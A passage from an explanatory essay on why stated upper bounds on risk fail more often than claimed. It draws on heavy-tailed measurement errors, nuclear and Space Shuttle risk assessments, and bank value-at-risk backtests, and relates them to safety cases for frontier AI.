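The normal curve has *x*² in its exponent, while this one has only |*x*|. Large surprises are more common because they no longer require an extreme draw from the stated curve. A draw somewhat far from the middle is enough if the spread is also somewhat larger than stated.

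Suppose the chance of exceeding some level is one in 1,000. Doubling the level's distance from the middle cuts that chance to about one in three billion under a normal curve, but only to about one in a million with an exponential tail.

In the version that Shlyakhter fitted to data, *t* is never below 1, because experts mostly understate their uncertainty. The weight on *t* is greatest at 1 and falls off above it like half a bell curve of width *u*. Hammitt and Shlyakhter later acknowledged that this version excludes experts whose ranges are too wide, and suggested trying versions that include them.

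### The Student-t tail

A different assumption about *t* gives an even heavier tail. Statisticians use the Student-t distribution when they have to estimate a spread from a few observations. Its shape depends on its "degrees of freedom", which in the simplest case is the number of observations minus one. It is almost a normal curve when there are many degrees of freedom, but with only one it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation.

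The same distribution applies when someone judged the spread instead of calculating it from data. In *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters*, Cowan (2018) assumes that the stated variance (the square of the stated spread) varies around the true variance following a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. The errors then follow a Student-t distribution with 1/(2*r*²) degrees of freedom, where *r* is roughly the relative error in the stated spread. If an expert knows the spread to within about 50%, *r* is 0.5 and there are two degrees of freedom, the same as if the expert had estimated the spread from three observations.

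An error of 50% in the spread is plausible. Cowan writes that when physicists set an uncertainty by fairly arbitrary choices, such as varying one setting of a calculation within a reasonable range, values differing by 50% or even a factor of two may all be defensible. Anyone estimating the spread of losses from AI is unlikely to know it more precisely than that.

The table gives the chance of exceeding a bound set 2.33 or 5 stated standard deviations above the median, assuming the median is correct.

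| True spread | Bound at 2.33 | Bound at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 1% | 0.00003% |
| Twice the stated spread | 12% | 0.6% |
| Three times the stated spread | 22% | 4.8% |
| Uncertain: Shlyakhter's curve, *u* = 1 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Uncertain: Shlyakhter's curve, *u* = 3 | 21% | 8% |
| Uncertain: Student-t, two degrees of freedom | 7% | 1.9% |

At 2.33 standard deviations, the Student-t gives fewer exceedances than a normal distribution with twice the stated spread. At five, it gives three times as many. At ten, its exceedance rate is one in 200, compared with only one in 2,300 for a normal distribution with three times the stated spread. A widened normal distribution is still normal, so a heavier-tailed distribution always gives more exceedances far enough out.

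Widening every range by a single factor therefore cannot correct all of an expert's bounds. If errors follow this Student-t, a correct 99% bound is 7.0 stated standard deviations above the median, three times as far as under a normal curve. A correct 99.9% bound is 22.3 above, more than seven times as far. If someone found that tripling their distance from the median fixed an expert's 99% bounds, and then tripled it for the 99.9% bounds too, the 99.9% bounds would still fail about 0.6% of the time, six times as often as they should.

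### How often measurements disagree

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) tested the uncertainties scientists stated for 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Earlier work, including Henrion and Fischhoff's review of physical constants, had used far fewer measurements. For every two measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by their combined stated uncertainty. If the uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed, differences of more than five standard deviations ("5 sigma") would occur in about one in 1.8 million pairs.

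| Type of measurement | Differ by more than 2 sigma | Differ by more than 5 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The row for physical constants comes from a small additional set covering seven quantities. At 2 sigma, disagreements are four to eight times as common as the normal curve predicts, and at 5 sigma they are 35,000 to 210,000 times as common.

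This pattern would not arise if scientists all understated their uncertainty by the same factor. For 18% of medical results to differ by more than 2 sigma, as they do, the true spread would have to be about one and a half times the stated one. A normal curve that wide would put 0.08% of differences beyond 5 sigma, but the actual share is 25 times that. Shlyakhter also tried a widened normal curve on an earlier set of physics data, and the fit was bad enough to rule it out.

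Student-t distributions fitted best, with between 1.6 and 3.3 degrees of freedom depending on the field, so the two degrees of freedom in the example above are typical of published science. Old or careless work does not explain the result. In the comparisons between laboratories, which had the heaviest tails, 93% of the data was less than 16 years old, and dropping data from before 2000 left most of the tails as heavy as before.

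Some of the extreme cases are blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. Others are honest errors that took years to find. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The institute took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component of the apparatus.

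The lightest tail came from six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. Their results fitted a t-distribution with about ten degrees of freedom, which still makes 5-sigma disagreements roughly a thousand times as common as under a normal curve. When the same laboratories did chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, the fit dropped back to about two degrees of freedom. Skilled people with good equipment can make the tail lighter on a familiar task, but the improvement did not carry over to a different kind of measurement.

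Bailey doubts that uncertainty about the spread is enough to explain tails this heavy. Most ways of mixing normal curves do not produce them, and the mixture behind the Student-t needs a specific pattern of errors in the spread. Bailey proposes that the tails come from how researchers look for hidden errors, which is by repeating a measurement under changed conditions. Repeats usually disagree when a hidden error is large, so researchers find most of the large errors and miss the small ones. If hidden errors of all sizes exist and large ones are not too rare, this filtering produces very nearly a Student-t, with more degrees of freedom when researchers make more independent checks. The low degrees of freedom in the data would then mean that most measurements had only a few truly independent checks, since repeats tend to share people, equipment and theory.

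The explanation depends on an assumption about how common large hidden errors are, which nobody can observe directly. If it is correct, a developer could lighten the tail of its risk estimate by adding checks that share as little as possible with the original analysis. A second team using the same tests and list of threats would help little.

### Projections of population and energy

Measurements have an advantage over risk estimates because the quantity already exists and someone can measure it again. Projections are closer to the estimates in a safety case. Shlyakhter examined the United Nations' projections from the early 1970s of national populations in 1985, and the US government's projections from 1983, 1985 and 1987 of energy production and use in 1990.

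Both sources gave low, middle and high figures without attaching a probability to the range. Shlyakhter assumed that forecasters meant the range to contain the truth 68% of the time, which makes half its width one standard deviation. This assumption favored the forecasters, because their errors would look worse if they had meant the range to be closer to certain. Even so, the best fit was *u* ≈ 3, compared with *u* ≈ 1 for physical measurements. At *u* = 3, almost half of true values are more than two stated standard deviations from the middle figure, instead of the expected 5%.

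These fits leave out the worst failures. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), a book chapter on the same data, excludes 31 of the 164 countries because their errors were extreme. Some of those errors came from unexpected migration or politically motivated reporting. The article excludes 50 countries, using a cutoff of ten standard deviations. The chapter also drops 144 of 544 energy projections because they missed by more than 100 standard deviations. Shlyakhter reasoned that errors this large could not come from uncertainty about the model's inputs. That justifies excluding them from a study of input uncertainty, but errors from any cause can make an upper bound on harm fail.

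Discarding measurements also affects the choice between the two kinds of tail. Bailey points out that every study reporting exponential tails in physics had discarded some measurements, and that the remaining data still had more extreme errors than an exponential curve predicts. In Shlyakhter's own test, the physics data were consistent with an exponential only for errors below four standard deviations. The exponential curve describes moderate errors fairly well, but it probably understates how often extreme ones occur.

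### Better measurements with the same surprises

The problem can persist as a field matures. Shlyakhter found this in measurements of the neutron lifetime, the average time that a neutron outside an atomic nucleus survives before it decays. Over several decades the measured values converged, and the errors became much smaller in seconds. But the physicists reduced their stated uncertainties about as fast, so the errors did not shrink relative to those uncertainties, and many were still more than two standard deviations. The energy forecasters did the same. Their 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than those from 1983, but the ranges were narrower too, so large misses relative to the range were just as common.

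Shlyakhter took the average of four measurements from 1990 as the true neutron lifetime, but the true value is still unsettled. According to *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (Silagadze, 2026), physicists who trap neutrons and count the survivors get 878.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Those who count decays in a passing beam get 888.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The results are 4.6 standard deviations apart. A recent beam experiment in Japan got 877.2 seconds, close to the trap result, but its uncertainty is too large to settle the question. Unless the gap comes from unknown physics, which is still possible, at least one group of careful experimenters has badly understated its uncertainty.

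Better tests of an AI model will probably make the developer's best estimate of its risk more accurate, but they will not make the upper bound more reliable if the developer narrows the range around that estimate to match.

### Widening ranges by a factor fitted to past errors

Shlyakhter proposes measuring the overconfidence in past estimates and correcting new ones for it. The analyst collects old estimates that came with stated uncertainties and whose true values are now known, divides each error by its stated standard deviation, plots how often errors of each size occurred, and finds the value of *u* whose curve fits best. The analyst then uses that curve instead of the normal one to set the new range. With the exponential curve, a 95% range extends 3.8 standard deviations either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for the normal curve.

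For the purchasing agent, the expert's 99% bound of $10 million was 2.33 standard deviations above the middle. The method raises that bound to $15.5 million (about 4.9 standard deviations above the middle) with *u* = 1, and to about $28 million (nearly 11 standard deviations) with *u* = 3.

Physicists use a simpler correction of this kind. The Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE*, the standard listing for the neutron lifetime, bases its main figure on trap measurements alone. When the group adds the one beam result of comparable precision, it widens the uncertainty by a "scale factor" of 2.2, because the results disagree by more than their stated uncertainties explain. This works only for errors that make results disagree. If every laboratory makes the same mistake, the results agree and the factor stays near one.

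Some evidence suggests that a fitted factor would apply to new estimates. The errors in the three sets of energy projections had very similar distributions, so a factor fitted to the 1983 set would also have suited the 1987 set. But all three sets predicted values for 1990, which makes the similarity weaker evidence, and nobody could have fitted the factor until that year's results came in.

The method's main weakness is that it needs a record of comparable past estimates. Shlyakhter acknowledged that the available records are usually only partly relevant and advised choosing the one that most resembles the problem. For sea-level rise, where no record of past forecast errors existed, the book chapter takes *u* = 1 from physical measurements and calls it a lower estimate. Cowan's approach also needs an input that someone has to supply, the relative error in the stated spread. Cowan expects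 analysts to get it by questioning the experts who set the original uncertainties, so the correction for overconfident judgement depends on another judgement by the same people. *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (2024), which applies the method to the mass of the top quark, also leaves that number to the analyst.

A default factor also doesn't account for the quality of each estimate, so it penalises careful work along with careless work. Shlyakhter dealt with this by applying the factor only after a standard analysis and reporting it separately, so that readers who disagree with it can remove it. A safety case could easily do the same, which would at least let readers see how much of the bound came from the correction.

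Heavy tails can also assign noticeable probability to impossible outcomes, and Shlyakhter left open how to cut off the tails when the limits are vague. The purchasing agent's $200 million account sets an obvious limit, but harm from frontier AI rarely has one.

No developer has a record of catastrophe bounds with known outcomes, so any factor used to correct such a bound has to come from another field. Estimates of AI risk are more like energy projections than particle measurements, because they depend on how people will use a changing technology. This is a reason to use *u* = 3, which gives a bound of $28 million, rather than *u* = 1, which gives $15.5 million. Even $28 million may be too low, because *u* = 3 comes from data that left out the worst misses.

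## Accidents left out of the risk model: spaceflight and nuclear power

Some of the forecasts Shlyakhter excluded had failed because the model left something out, such as an unexpected migration. The same problem is easier to study in risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft. Engineers start these estimates by listing possible accidents, and any accident they leave off the list adds nothing to the total risk.

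### Adding up the listed accidents

The method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it as a way to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

For a nuclear plant, analysts first list "initiating events", such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of outside electricity. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Every path through the tree that ends in a damaged reactor core is an accident sequence. Analysts then use a second diagram, the fault tree, to break down each system's failure into failures of pumps, valves and people. They take the rates of these failures from operating records where they can.

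Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators that each fail to start one time in 50, and the operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If these failures are independent, this sequence damages the core 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 times a year, or once in 500,000 years. Analysts repeat the calculation for every other sequence and add up the results.

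The probabilistic risk assessment for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*). The initiating events include 26 for earthquakes, three for aircraft crashes and one for a solar storm. Even so, nobody can prove that the set of accident sequences is complete.

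Leaving a sequence out has the same effect on the sum as giving it a probability of zero. Siu and colleagues explain that analysts may omit a sequence without believing it impossible, because they judged it unimportant, placed it outside the scope of the study, or did not know about it. Published uncertainty ranges rarely make up for these omissions, since they usually reflect doubts about inputs, such as how often a pump fails, and analysts typically do not quantify "unknown unknowns". The 95th percentile from a PRA therefore bounds only the risk from listed accidents.

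Early PRAs missed or barely analyzed some classes of accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants, gave only a cursory analysis of a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Analysts developed detailed fire models afterwards. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk of core damage at low power or during shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power. Where the two were equal, a PRA that covered only full power left out half the risk of core damage.

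Analysts' estimates were better for the events and failures they had included in their models. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) generally agreed with operating records. The experts who estimated the frequencies of initiating events for early PRAs erred on the side of caution, giving higher frequencies than later data supported.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

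Analysts can also make mistakes in the reasoning that turns the list into a number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that covers any such flaw, including a missing accident. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* mean that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. Analysts who put the risk at one in a million have estimated only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The full probability is

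*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

*P*(*X*) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 11 times the stated figure, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table applies the same two assumptions to other stated risks.

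| Stated risk | Full risk | Full risk ÷ stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 11 |
| 1 in ten million | 1 in 99,000 | 101 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,001 |

The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, but under these assumptions the full risk cannot fall below about one in 100,000, however low the calculated risk is. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues requires a risk below one in ten million a year. To meet that limit if a flawed argument meant a 1% risk, the chance of a flaw would have to be less than one in 100,000.

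Ord and colleagues consider even one in 1,000 an optimistic estimate of how often papers are seriously flawed. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model estimates that the rate would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this higher rate as a lower bound on serious flaws because many flawed papers are never retracted.

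They also divide soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model based on that theory, and a correct calculation. The probability that the whole argument is sound is then

*P*(*A*) = *P*(theory) × *P*(model | theory) × *P*(calculation)

Only the last part has much data. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. At that rate, an analysis with 100 such calculations has almost a 10% chance of at least one mistake.

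These are rough proxies. Most arithmetic slips would not change a verdict on safety, and a biomedical paper gets a different kind of review from a reactor study. The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and it matters just as much. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 in their own example, where the table uses 1%. With the same chance of a flaw, their value turns a stated risk of one in a billion into just over one in a million, a tenth of the figure in the table. The formula gives good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but how much to correct it is a matter of judgement.

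One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this for moderate probabilities, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, nearly any other value would be higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no low estimate can be justified. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. This requires that the arguments not share a mistake, but two PRAs based on the same list of accidents probably do.

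### What NASA believed about the Space Shuttle

In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would have expected to lose one Shuttle in 270 years of daily launches. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

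NASA had stopped using numerical risk assessment during the Apollo programme, after a probabilistic risk assessment gave the missions less than a 5% chance of success. Apollo's success then seemed to show that careful design was enough. For the Shuttle, engineers examined how each part could fail and classified it by the worst effect of a failure, according to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). A part whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle was "Criticality 1", and NASA could fly with it only under a waiver that explained why the part was acceptable. The category reflected how bad a failure could be but not how likely it was. The council's committee found that the explanations in the waivers served to justify existing designs, with little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the possible failures.

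Near the end of the programme, NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest Shuttle PRA, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to estimate retrospectively the risk at important points from the first flight onwards. The published figure for the first flight is one in 12.

Another published figure, one in nine, comes from a *Florida Today* article about NASA's internal study. Westgard (2011) quoted the article in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* in February 2011, before Hamlin's paper came out. The article put the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16. The one in 12 figure comes from Hamlin's later paper and applies only to the first flight. The gap may be partly due to ejection seats, which the earliest flights carried. In a review of Shuttle software errors, Orr (2015) quotes an entry from the published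 analysis in which a software error kills the crew during ascent only if the ejection seats also fail to save them.

Both figures come from a model, and the flight record does not strongly support them. If the newspaper's figures were right, NASA had only a 7% chance of getting through the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. The engineers' one in 100 fits the whole record fairly well, since it predicts 1.35 losses in 135 flights and there were two. The managers' figure does not fit at all, since it implies about a one in 4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights.

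### Measuring the risk that nobody had listed

A careful probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in the early 1980s would have come far closer to the Shuttle's actual risk than the managers did, but its estimate would still have been too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates the size of the gap. It replaces the early probabilities of booster failure and debris damage in NASA's retrospective figures with the much lower present-day ones, as if the two accidents had never revealed these dangers. Just before Challenger's last launch, the 25th Shuttle flight, the actual risk was about five times the resulting figure. If the actual risk was one in ten, a detailed PRA at the time would have given about one in 50.

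On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. On Columbia, foam from the tank punctured the edge of a wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another through a connection that engineers had not designed. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) handles designed connections well but usually misses ones like these, and testing each part separately tends to miss them too. Flying the complete vehicle could reveal them, but NASA could not afford enough test flights to show that such failures were improbable.

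For rockets, Benjamin and colleagues used the much richer launch records, which cover 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, including 390 failures. They compared each rocket's early failure rate with its later one and separated the risks that engineers had recognised at the start from those they had missed or underrated. They made similar estimates for other technologies.

| System | Actual risk ÷ known risk |
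|---|---|
| Molniya/Soyuz rockets | 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before Challenger | 5 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 87th flight | 3 |
| Atlas rockets | 3 |
| Delta rockets | 1 |
| Early nuclear power | 4 to 10 |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | 6 |
| US Army systems | 3 |

The Soviet Union developed Molniya/Soyuz under extreme time pressure, and the United States developed Atlas under somewhat less. Delta's engineers started from an existing rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor's failures had already exposed most of the hidden problems by the time Delta first flew.

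The ratios depend on judgement as well as counting. For the Army systems and the hydro-mechanical devices, Benjamin and colleagues assumed that better technology had halved the risk and attributed the rest of the improvement to hidden problems. The Shuttle ratio may be too low because it includes only dangers discovered by the time of the analysis. Dangers that never caused trouble are missing from both the actual and the known risk.

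### How the hidden risk falls

In the curves that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, total risk halved about every 40 flights for all four vehicles, although their initial risks were very different. After 125 flights, each vehicle's risk had fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. They attribute the common rate to a shared policy of changing the design or operating procedures to remove hidden problems whenever they were discovered.

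Hamlin found that the Shuttle's actual risk fell in steps and did not improve appreciably during the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began hitting the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold. NASA gained experience from the successful flights before Challenger, but those flights did little to make the next one safer, and the largest improvements came only after fatal accidents.

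### Adding a margin

Benjamin and colleagues, whose work NASA funded, propose adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. The margin is a multiple of the known risk, and the multiple depends on how the organisation builds and runs the system.

| Conditions | Margin, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0 |
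| Mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost, familiar technology | About 1 |
| Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety | About 2 |
| Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, new technology or designs beyond past experience | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 |

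Suppose NASA requires the risk of losing a crew to be below one in 200, and a PRA for a new spacecraft gives one in 500. The spacecraft meets the limit on calculated risk alone. A margin of four adds four times the calculated risk to account for accidents the PRA leaves out, which brings the total to one in 100, so the spacecraft fails. To pass, it would need a calculated risk below one in 1,000.

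Each margin is roughly one less than the ratio of actual to known risk for a comparable system, so the Shuttle's ratio of five becomes a margin of four. The exception is Delta, whose ratio of one implies a margin of zero. The guidelines set a margin of about one for systems like it, which is more cautious than the data require.

Benjamin and colleagues use a multiple because repairs often reduce listed and unlisted risks together. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple does not work for a narrow repair that prevents only one accident.

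A multiple also gives very different results from the formula of Ord and colleagues when the stated risk is tiny. If a PRA gives one in a billion, the largest margin raises it only to one in 100 million, while the formula raises it to one in 100,000, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1% risk if there is one. The history behind the margins doesn't show which is right at that level, because the known risks in it were all far higher, from about one in 14 per launch for Molniya/Soyuz to one in 20,000 per year for a nuclear reactor. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' one in 100,000 by five would have given one in 20,000, which was still far too low. The margins are meant for careful PRAs of fairly ordinary risks, so applying them to AI catastrophes means extrapolating beyond both that kind of analysis and that kind of risk.

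### The nuclear record

The Reactor Safety Study, or Rasmussen report, estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Critics attacked the study soon after it appeared, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a committee under Harold Lewis to review it. After the review, the Commission announced that it did not consider the study's numerical estimates of overall risk reliable (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

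Three Mile Island followed in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues count these as three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the study's estimate. The first two happened within about the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the estimate. These two ratios give their range of 4 to 10 for early nuclear power.

The causes of the accidents matter more than the ratio. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, a factor the study had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. If Fukushima is the only one of the three that came from a known risk, then known risks caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's estimate of one in 20,000. On that count, the study was about right on the risks it included,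 but most of the accidents came from causes it had omitted.

Three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, the chance of seeing three or more would still have been 4%. The study also covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design.

Raju compares the record with the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer reactors. Areva estimated the frequency of core damage in its EPR at one in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and Westinghouse estimated the AP1000's at one in two million. Officials of India's nuclear power company gave one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju counts eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation through the end of 2012, or one in 1,906. The observed rate is about 700 to 5,000 times those estimates.

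To test whether chance could explain the difference, Raju assumes that accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, and that every value of λ is equally likely before looking at the data. After *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below a very low figure λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀*T*)^(*n*+1) / (*n* + 1)!

For the EPR, the expected number of accidents over the whole world's experience, λ₀*T*, is only 0.011. Given the eight that occurred, the formula puts the probability that λ₀ is right at about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. When Raju assumes that safety improves exponentially with experience and counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one accident, the probability rises to about one in 100 billion.

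This rules out the manufacturers' figures for reactors that have operated, but it is weaker evidence against their figures for new designs. Raju's second calculation assumes that safety has improved at most 50-fold since the first commercial reactors. An EPR would have to be about 700 times as safe as the historical average to match Areva's figure, so the assumption almost excludes that figure before any data are considered. A manufacturer could reply that a new design is fundamentally different from earlier ones, but it would have no operating record to prove it.

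### How one wave disabled 12 generators

Very low figures in a PRA usually come from multiplying the failure rates of backup systems. Raju cites a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years. Multiplying these rates is correct only if nothing can disable all three subsystems together.

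The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had prepared for a tsunami about six metres high. The one that struck in March 2011 was more than twice that height, and it disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

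A rare shared cause can outweigh independent failures. In the earlier example, two generators that each failed one time in 50 would both fail once in 2,500 power cuts. If one power cut in 1,000 also comes with a flood that disables both, they fail together about once in 710. Making each generator ten times as reliable would reduce this only to about once in 996, because the flood would still disable both.

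The Reactor Safety Study drew nuclear analysts' attention to shared causes of failure, and the Leibstadt PRA has 350 groups of components that could fail together. But analysts still have to think of each cause and estimate how often it will occur. For a large tsunami, that estimate depends on sparse evidence about extreme events.

### The regulators' reply

After Fukushima, critics pointed out that the accident record looked much worse than the PRAs' estimates. Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by years of operation treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. In recent American PRAs, the estimated frequency of core damage ranges across plants from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Operators have also made many changes since Three Mile Island, some prompted by accidents and others by PRAs. A rate that includes Chernobyl and the reactors of the 1960s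 is a poor estimate for an American plant today.

Researchers disagree even on the number of accidents. Siu and colleagues list estimates based on anywhere from three to 11, depending on whether researchers included small fuel melts and experimental reactors and whether they counted Fukushima once or three times. The resulting frequencies range from about one in 10,000 to one in 500 per reactor-year, though the highest covers only one type of reactor. American plants have had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. That record is consistent with a frequency anywhere from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,250 per reactor-year, a range that includes the average of one in 20,000 from recent American PRAs.

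This average matches the figure in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, but Siu and colleagues call the match largely a coincidence. The 1975 figure left out numerical estimates for earthquakes and for fires and floods inside the plant, while the recent average includes them and applies to improved plants.

Luck also affects the count. Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres from Daiichi, was hit by the same earthquake and tsunami. Wheatley and colleagues explain that one of its four outside power lines survived and its operators prevented core damage. Daini came close to an accident, but a count of accidents leaves it out.

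Wheatley and colleagues use such near misses to get more data. For each one, an analyst estimates the probability that it would have ended in core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. The American rate estimated this way fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and now agrees with PRA estimates of less than one in 10,000. This is the best evidence for current PRAs, but near misses also suggest that early PRAs underestimated the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own analysis of near misses put the rate for 1969–1979 at about one in 430, or 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

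The method is only a partly independent check, because analysts use PRA models to judge how close each near miss came to disaster. A model that omits a route to core damage can also make a near miss look harmless. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may not fully capture rare accidents worse than the plant's designers planned for. They also cite a finding that the Commission's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

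Regulators also answer that they do not rely on the total. Siu and colleagues stress that the Commission never bases a decision on PRA alone. It also considers compliance with its rules, safety margins, continued monitoring and defence in depth (several layers of protection in case one fails). And it often uses PRA to compare a plant before and after a proposed change. An accident missing from both calculations largely cancels out, provided the change does not affect it. Wheatley and colleagues likewise think PRA is mainly useful for comparing options rather than for producing absolute figures. A claim that the total risk is below one in ten million a year makes no such comparison, so the full risk from every missing accident counts against it.

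## Bank loss limits in calm markets and in crises

Researchers can check reactor risk estimates against only a handful of accidents, but banks supply a new bound and a new outcome every trading day. Each evening a large bank states its one-day 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss that its trading positions should have only a 1% chance of exceeding the next day. Bankers call a loss larger than the VaR an "exception", and they call comparing past VaR figures with actual losses "backtesting".

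Banks calculate VaR with a computer model, whereas the finance chiefs used their own judgement to forecast stock returns, so VaR backtests don't measure how well people guess. But researchers can use them to check thousands of 99% bounds from organisations that have good data, daily feedback and a regulator counting the failures.

### How a bank calculates VaR

Most banks use historical simulation, which means they calculate what their current positions would have gained or lost on each day of the recent past.

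Suppose a bank holds $200 million of shares and $100 million of a foreign currency, and looks back over the past 500 trading days. On one of those days, share prices fell 3% and the currency rose 1%. The bank's current positions would have lost $6 million on the shares and made $1 million on the currency, for a net loss of $5 million. The bank repeats this for the other 499 days and ranks the results. Its VaR is the loss that only five of the 500 days exceed.

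Pitz describes an expert who sets a bound from remembered cases. The bank does much the same, but it uses a complete record of hundreds of cases. If tomorrow's market behaves like the past 500 days, the loss has about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

Real portfolios depend on thousands of prices. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large US banks, three of which used standard historical simulation. The banks used between one and five years of past data, and new market data took about a month on average to enter the calculation.

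### Right on average, wrong in the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen divided the record at June 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities began to collapse. They also calculated a benchmark for each bank by applying historical simulation to its trading results from the previous two years. The table gives the share of days on which losses exceeded each limit.

| Bank | Own VaR, before June 2007 | Own VaR, from June 2007 | Benchmark, before | Benchmark, from |
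|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| 5 | – | 2.7% | – | 5.1% |

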